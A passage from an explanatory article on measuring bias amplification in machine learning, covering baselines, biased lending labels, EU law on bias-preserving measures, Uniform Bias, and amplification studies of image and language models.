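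$$D_{\hat Y}^{\text{test}}-D_Y^{\text{train}}=\left(D_{\hat Y}^{\text{test}}-D_Y^{\text{test}}\right)+\left(D_Y^{\text{test}}-D_Y^{\text{train}}\right)$$

The last term reflects chance differences between the two samples or a real change in the population, and it can make even a perfect model seem to add bias. Using the training data as the baseline also makes the result less precise, because the labels and predictions are then for different people.

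A test baseline avoids this but, as with SBA, can count bias copied from the training data as added bias. Suppose the label disparity is 0.30 in the training data and 0.20 in the test data, and the model's predictions on the test set have a disparity of 0.30. The model added 0.10 relative to the test labels but nothing relative to the training labels. Its predictions show a larger disparity than the records of the people now affected, but the learning procedure may only have preserved the training disparity and applied it to a population where the gap had narrowed.

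Comparing a model's predictions on its training data with the training labels would measure both disparities on the same people, but a model that had memorised that data would then appear to add no bias. Reporting the disparities in the training labels, test labels and test predictions lets readers calculate the added bias relative to either set of labels.

When the training labels are almost balanced, the sign of the directional score depends on a small difference that sampling error can reverse. If the true rates of favourable labels are 51% and 49%, a training sample of 100 people per group will show the groups in the wrong order nearly 40% of the time. The same predictions would then count as reducing bias instead of amplifying it.

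## When the data are a poor or missing baseline

The main objection to measuring added bias is that a discriminatory model can score zero. Added bias is usually measured against labels, and labels can record past discrimination. A model that reproduces such labels exactly also reproduces the discrimination but adds no bias, so anyone who takes a score of zero as a sign of fairness will accept the model.

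Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in each of the lender's groups deserved approval, and past loan officers recorded all 60 in group A as good risks but only 40 of the 60 in group B. A model that matches every label approves 60 applicants in A and 40 in B. Its added bias by subtraction, HFM, directional score and differential fairness amplification are all zero. Yet it rejects 20 deserving applicants in group B and none in group A.

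Write $D^*$ for the disparity in what people deserved, which is zero here. The unfair part of the prediction disparity is then

$$D_{\hat Y}-D^*=(D_{\hat Y}-D_Y)+(D_Y-D^*)$$

The first term on the right is the added bias and the second is the bias in the labels. For the model that copies the labels, the equation becomes 0.20 = 0 + 0.20. For the original loan model, which approved 70 and 30 applicants, it becomes 0.40 = 0.20 + 0.20.

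SBA and the multi-attribute scores also rise when a model reduces bias, so a correction can count as bias. A model that approved exactly the 60 deserving applicants in each group would get the same scores as the original loan model, which doubled the gap.

A model that perfectly copies the labels in its data scores zero by definition. Whether those labels are biased depends on the records. Past lending decisions are often biased, while labels for ovens in photographs are less likely to be. A score of zero therefore does not imply that the model is fair.

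### Two views of a gap in the labels

Foulds and colleagues trace the disagreement to two views of society. Under one, the principle of infra-marginality, differences between groups in merit or risk are legitimate, so a system is biased only if its disparities are worse than society's. A lender who held this view would accept the 0.20 gap in the records and object only to what the model added to it.

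The opposing view comes from intersectionality, which studies how disadvantages such as racism and sexism combine. On this view, groups may differ in measured merit, but much of the difference comes from unfair conditions. For example, a university might train an admissions model on past students' grades. Poverty, discrimination and poor access to healthcare lower some students' grades, so even an accurate prediction of grades may be a poor basis for a fair decision. Foulds and colleagues argue that if potential is similar across groups, similar outcomes are usually the right aim. They allow for exceptions, such as when groups apply to different departments.

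When nobody knows how much of a disparity comes from structural oppression, one suggestion is to treat total and added unfairness as informal "upper and lower bounds". For the loan model, total $\epsilon$ is 0.847, of which the model added 0.442. By subtraction, the bounds are 0.40 and 0.20.

For subtraction, the equation above puts the unfair part of the gap between 0.20 and 0.40 if the deserved disparity is between zero and the label disparity, but not otherwise. If 60 people in A and 70 in B deserved loans, the unfair part would be 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, above the upper bound. If 70 in A and 40 in B deserved them, it would be 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, below the lower bound. Calling the two figures bounds therefore assumes that past decisions exaggerated a real difference or invented one, and did not hide or reverse one.

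The gap between the bounds can be large in practice. Wang and Russakovsky calculated their group-to-task score for COMPAS at a range of thresholds. The score was close to zero at almost all of them, but the gap in false positive rates between two racial groups was large at every realistic threshold. (The result depends on the measure, since the hierarchical model described earlier estimated the tool's amplification at around 0.5 in log ratios.)

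Wang and Russakovsky conclude that a lack of amplification doesn't show that a risk tool is fair. Its training labels typically come from arrest records, which reflect policing as well as crime. A defendant's risk can also change, so a tool that treats it as fixed may distract from ways to reduce it. They recommend their score for tasks where the correct labels are known and a model ought to match them, such as detecting automated social media accounts without wrongly flagging names from particular regions.

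### Bias-preserving measures in EU law

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) turn the objection into a legal argument. They call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a perfectly accurate classifier always satisfies it, and "bias transforming" otherwise. Equal opportunity and predictive parity are bias preserving, while demographic parity is bias transforming. By this definition, a requirement of zero added bias is also bias preserving.

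Wachter and colleagues classify 13 of the 20 fairness measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving. Two of the 13 qualify only if perfect predictions are possible without using the protected attribute.

Their opening example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 after the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. The algorithm matched each school's grades to its past results, so strong pupils at schools with weak results received lower grades than they deserved. This disproportionately affected pupils from ethnic minorities. The algorithm worked well when judged by how closely it reproduced past results.

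EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The discrimination doesn't have to be intentional. The claimant must first present evidence of a disadvantage, and the organisation must then prove that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate.

Wachter and colleagues argue that an accurate model trained to satisfy a bias-preserving measure makes the claimant's task easier. Such a model tends to repeat past disparities, and evidence of those disparities may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation. The organisation may then find it hard to prove necessity, because a bias-transforming measure could have achieved the same aim with less harm. This is how Wachter and colleagues think courts should reason, and courts have not adopted it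 as a rule.

Other papers caution against inferring too much from any statistic. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that equal rates neither establish nor rule out discrimination. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, find that fairness measures and the reasoning of the EU's highest court often rest on unstated moral assumptions.

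"Bias transforming" is also a loose category. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (2024) objects that its technical meaning is unclear, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that it is less uniform than "bias preserving" because they define it as whatever is not bias preserving. *Privilege Scores* (2025) tries to be more explicit by measuring how much privilege each person gets from the protected attribute in a particular decision.

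Bias-transforming measures can also do harm. If a lender enforced demographic parity without considering income, it might lend to people who can't repay, and the resulting bankruptcies could deepen the original inequality. Wachter and colleagues value these measures mainly because they force an organisation to decide openly which disparities it will accept.

Their objection concerns measures that govern decisions about people. For diagnosis and testing, they recommend using both kinds of measure. A lender could therefore measure added bias to investigate a model without requiring it to be zero before deployment.

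### The case for measuring added bias

Measuring added bias helps to locate a problem. If a lender's records and predictions have the same gap, the lender should examine the records, as with the engineer whose assessors gave women biased ratings. If the gap is much larger in the predictions, the lender should examine the threshold, the features and the training.

People can also agree on the added bias without agreeing on what applicants deserved, because $D_{\hat Y}-D_Y$ doesn't include $D^*$. If two models make predictions for the same people, the labels cancel out of the comparison. A model with a gap of 0.25 is 0.15 closer to parity than one with a gap of 0.40, whatever the labels are.

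The objection therefore applies mainly to scores of zero or below. A positive score is a concern on either view of society, unless the labels understate a real difference. If the labels already disadvantage group B unfairly, a model that widens the gap adds to the unfairness.

However, the measure doesn't show which remedy would have the greater effect. The lender in the earlier example knows only each applicant's group, and its model added 0.80 to the gap in the labels. If 60 people in each group deserved approval and the lender corrected the labels, every applicant would score 0.60 and the lender would approve everyone. Correcting the data would remove the whole gap, including the part counted as added bias.

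Likewise, a lender who fixes only the training may still have a model that copies biased labels. Measuring added bias after each change would show how the sources of bias interact, but the lender would need better information about the labels to judge whether a remaining gap is fair.

### Errors in the labels

Biased labels also affect fairness standards that treat the labels as correct. The table compares the model that copies the lender's labels with one that approves everyone who deserved approval. In rows with two figures, the first is for A and the second is for B.

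| | Copies the labels | Approves the deserving |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 60, 40 | 60, 60 |
| **Judged by the labels** | | |
| Accuracy | 100% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 0.67 |
| Added bias | 0 | −0.20 |
| **Judged by what people deserved** | | |
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| True positive rate | 1.00, 0.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |
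| Share of approvals that are right | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Unfair disparity | 0.20 | 0 |

Measured against the labels, the two models score the same on equal opportunity, but the one that copies the labels scores better on accuracy and predictive parity. A developer could therefore reject the fair model solely because of the loan officers' mistakes.

*Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) explains that an analyst needs to know what bias the data contain to choose a suitable measure of bias. The paper considers what happens when an analyst misjudges the kind of bias in the data and chooses a measure on that basis.

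One way forward is to estimate the errors. Let $\alpha$ be the share of deserving people in a group whose labels are wrongly unfavourable, and $\beta$ the share of undeserving people whose labels are wrongly favourable. If the recorded favourable rate is $r$, the deserved rate is

$$p=\frac{r-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In group B, $r$ is 0.40, $\alpha$ is 20/60 and $\beta$ is zero, so $p$ is 0.60. A lender would have to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by carefully reviewing a random sample of cases, and the reviewers might share the loan officers' prejudices. But even a rough estimate can narrow the bounds. If the labels in A are correct and $\alpha$ in B is between 0.20 and 0.33, the deserved disparity is between 0 and 0.10. The unfair part of the loan model's gap is then between 0.30 and 0.40, rather than 0.20 and 0.40.

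### Uniform Bias

Analysts can also measure the bias of the data directly. Scarone, Viola and colleagues (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, propose a measure called Uniform Bias. It is the percentage by which a group's favourable rate falls short of the rate for the whole population. If $r_g$ is the group's rate and $r$ the overall rate,

$$\text{UB}=1-\frac{r_g}{r}$$

In one example, a company hires 200 of 600 applicants, and 150 of the applicants are women. At the overall rate, it would hire 50 women. If it hires 40 women, Uniform Bias is 0.2, and if it hires 60, Uniform Bias is −0.2. In the Adult census data, 1,179 women have high incomes, but the overall rate would imply 2,594, so Uniform Bias is 0.55.

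AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026), an article by Scarone, argues that the ratio of two groups' rates has a blind spot. Two datasets can have the same ratio but a Uniform Bias of 1.5% in one and 75% in the other. The difference comes from the size of the groups. If $P$ is the group's share of the population and $q$ is its rate divided by the other group's rate, then

$$\text{UB}=\frac{(1-P)(1-q)}{1-P(1-q)}$$

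Uniform Bias can't exceed $1-q$, so a value of 75% requires the ratio $q$ to be 0.25 or less. With such a ratio, Uniform Bias falls to 1.5% only if the disadvantaged group makes up more than 99% of the population. Its members then get favourable outcomes at nearly the overall rate, because they are nearly the whole population. But everyone else is at least four times as likely as they are to get a favourable outcome. The ratio shows that advantage better, so each measure can miss something.

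Another limitation of Uniform Bias is that it understates the shortfall in the loan example. The overall rate of favourable labels is 0.50, so Uniform Bias for group B is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. This implies a target of 50 approvals, but 60 people deserved one, so the actual shortfall is a third. The measure is too low because the loan officers' mistakes lowered the overall rate as well as B's rate.

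Uniform Bias also can't distinguish a mistake in the records from a real difference between groups, so the method lets experts replace the overall rate with their own target. With a target of 0.60, Uniform Bias for group B would be 0.33. The result then depends on the experts' judgement, which the target makes explicit.

Scarone and colleagues use the measure to decide which rows to add to a dataset or delete from it. In the Adult data, about 3,045 records of high-income women would have to be added for women to have high incomes at the same rate as men. In their example, a bank can find only 3,000. If it also adds 4,500 low-income men, it needs to add only 2,077 high-income women.

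This equalizes the rates without altering anyone's record, so it doesn't correct wrong labels. It also changes the baseline. Once the training labels have no disparity, any disparity in the predictions for those people counts as added bias, including disparity that the original records would have explained.

AIhub reports that training six kinds of model on adjusted versions of three datasets never reduced performance significantly. For COMPAS, exact parity would have required over 182,000 new records, but an approximate solution nearly achieved it with about 11,600.

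### When there are no labels

Even a lender with accurate historical records loses its baseline once it starts using the model, because it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Wachter and colleagues note that finding out might require approving some applicants at random, which few banks would do. The lender can keep monitoring the prediction disparity, but it can measure the added bias only on older data.

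Added bias is harder to measure in models that generate text or pictures. A request for a picture of an engineer has no correct answer to compare the engineer's gender against. The training data may contain billions of examples, and companies often keep them secret. Researchers therefore use another baseline, such as a sample of the training data, statistics about the population, or an earlier version of the model.

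### Training captions as the baseline

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how easily the first kind of comparison can go wrong. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on public pairs of pictures and captions, about 2.3 billion of them in English. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 training pictures whose captions contained the occupation's name and generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

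A separate model classified the gender of the person in each picture. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification for an occupation is

$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

The average was 12.57 percentage points, but most of this came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. On average, 59.5% of the captions explicitly indicated gender, while none of the prompts did. People were also more likely to mention gender in a caption when it was unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

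Women made up 25% of the people in the training pictures of engineers but 10% of those in the generated pictures, an apparent amplification of 15 points. However, only 10% of the training pictures whose captions didn't state a gender showed women. The model had reproduced the proportion found in training pictures whose captions resembled the prompt.

Other differences had a similar effect. Some training captions containing "president" referred to presidents of companies and local associations, but the model usually drew a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore tried several ways to make the prompts and captions more alike.

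| Comparison | Average amplification, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The 0.68 is partly a result of the design. When a caption stated a gender, the model followed it 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. The 2.05 better indicates how the model behaves when a caption doesn't state a gender, though it comes from long captions that ordinary users would rarely write.

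The mismatch didn't explain all of the amplification from short prompts. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt about a face but 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone in the occupation. Average amplification differed significantly from zero for two of the four prompts. The component that interprets prompts could be part of the cause, since another company had trained it on data that aren't public.

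The matched figures are the right ones for judging whether training strengthened an association. But users write short prompts, and the pictures they get are more stereotyped than the training pictures as a whole. The 12.57 figure therefore reasonably describes what users see, but it isn't evidence that the model exaggerated what it learned. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which would address the mismatch in the data.

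### Population statistics as the baseline

Comparing a model's outputs with the real world doesn't require the training data. But it measures the combined effect of the data and the model, so a gap could come from either.

Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the choice of baseline matters with FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They measured how strongly it linked occupations with pronouns and compared the same outputs with four baselines. The table gives their directional scores with 95% confidence intervals.

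| Baseline | Occupation's influence on the pronoun | Pronoun's influence on the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 ± 0.023 | 0.008 ± 0.005 |
| Equal use of "he", "she" and "they" | 0.091 ± 0.015 | 0.006 ± 0.004 |
| English Wikipedia, part of the training data | 0.037 ± 0.031 | 0.000 ± 0.004 |
| US labour statistics, 2016 | −0.125 ± 0.003 | −0.009 ± 0.005 |

An analyst could report from the same outputs either that the model amplified bias or that it reduced bias. The score of −0.125 also does not reveal the general preference for "he", which strengthened the gender association for some occupations and weakened it for others.

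Labour statistics can be biased, as labels can, because they record who holds a job, which may reflect discrimination in hiring. They also differ between countries and years. A model that matched them would be suitable for estimating the make-up of a workforce, but not necessarily for illustrating a careers guide. Equal shares might be a better target for the guide, although comparing the model's output with them measures total disparity rather than the disparity the model added.

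### The model before a training stage

Developers usually train language models in stages, so they can compare a model's behaviour before and after a given stage. For this they need the earlier version of the model but not its original training data. They can also give both versions the same prompts, which avoids the mismatch in the image study.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) used this baseline to study reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people or another model compare pairs of answers, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to get higher rewards. A preference shows which answer was better but not why, so the reward model may learn to reward an irrelevant feature that good answers happen to share.

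The researchers deliberately created this situation by training a language model to give good answers containing the word "AI" and worse answers without it. They then asked GPT-4.1 to rank the answers. In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected answer did. Human raters showed a similar pattern.

They then used these preferences to train two other models that had no such link between the word and quality. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. This "bias rate" measures how often a keyword is used, not social bias. The comparison uses the version of each model whose answers won most often against the original model's.

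Hahm and colleagues built the flaw into the preferences, so their experiment is good evidence that this stage can amplify an irrelevant feature, but they leave open whether it does so in ordinary training. In a separate test, they replaced the keyword with nine other biases, including claims that one gender is superior. All nine became more common when the reward model chose the best of several answers. But those answers came from models that the researchers had trained to combine the bias with quality, and choosing among a model's answers doesn't change the model.

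Using an earlier version of a model as the baseline measures only the bias that one training stage added. If the model already gave sexist answers 10% of the time and a later stage left that rate unchanged, the added bias would be zero, just as it is for a model that copies biased labels.

The three baselines can complement one another. Suppose women are 17% of engineers in the population and 25% in the training pictures. An image model shows women in 14% of its pictures of engineers after its first stage of training and 10% after its last.

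| Change | Women's share | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| From the population to the training pictures | 17% to 25% | +8 |
| From the training pictures to the first model | 25% to 14% | −11 |
| From the first model to the final model | 14% to 10% | −4 |
| Total | 17% to 10% | −7 |

In this invented example, a developer who compared the final model only with the population would find a shortfall of 7 points and might blame the training pictures, even though women were over-represented in them. To interpret the fall of 11 points, the developer would also need to check the pictures whose captions resemble the prompts. If women were 14% of the engineers in those pictures, the first stage of training would have added no bias.
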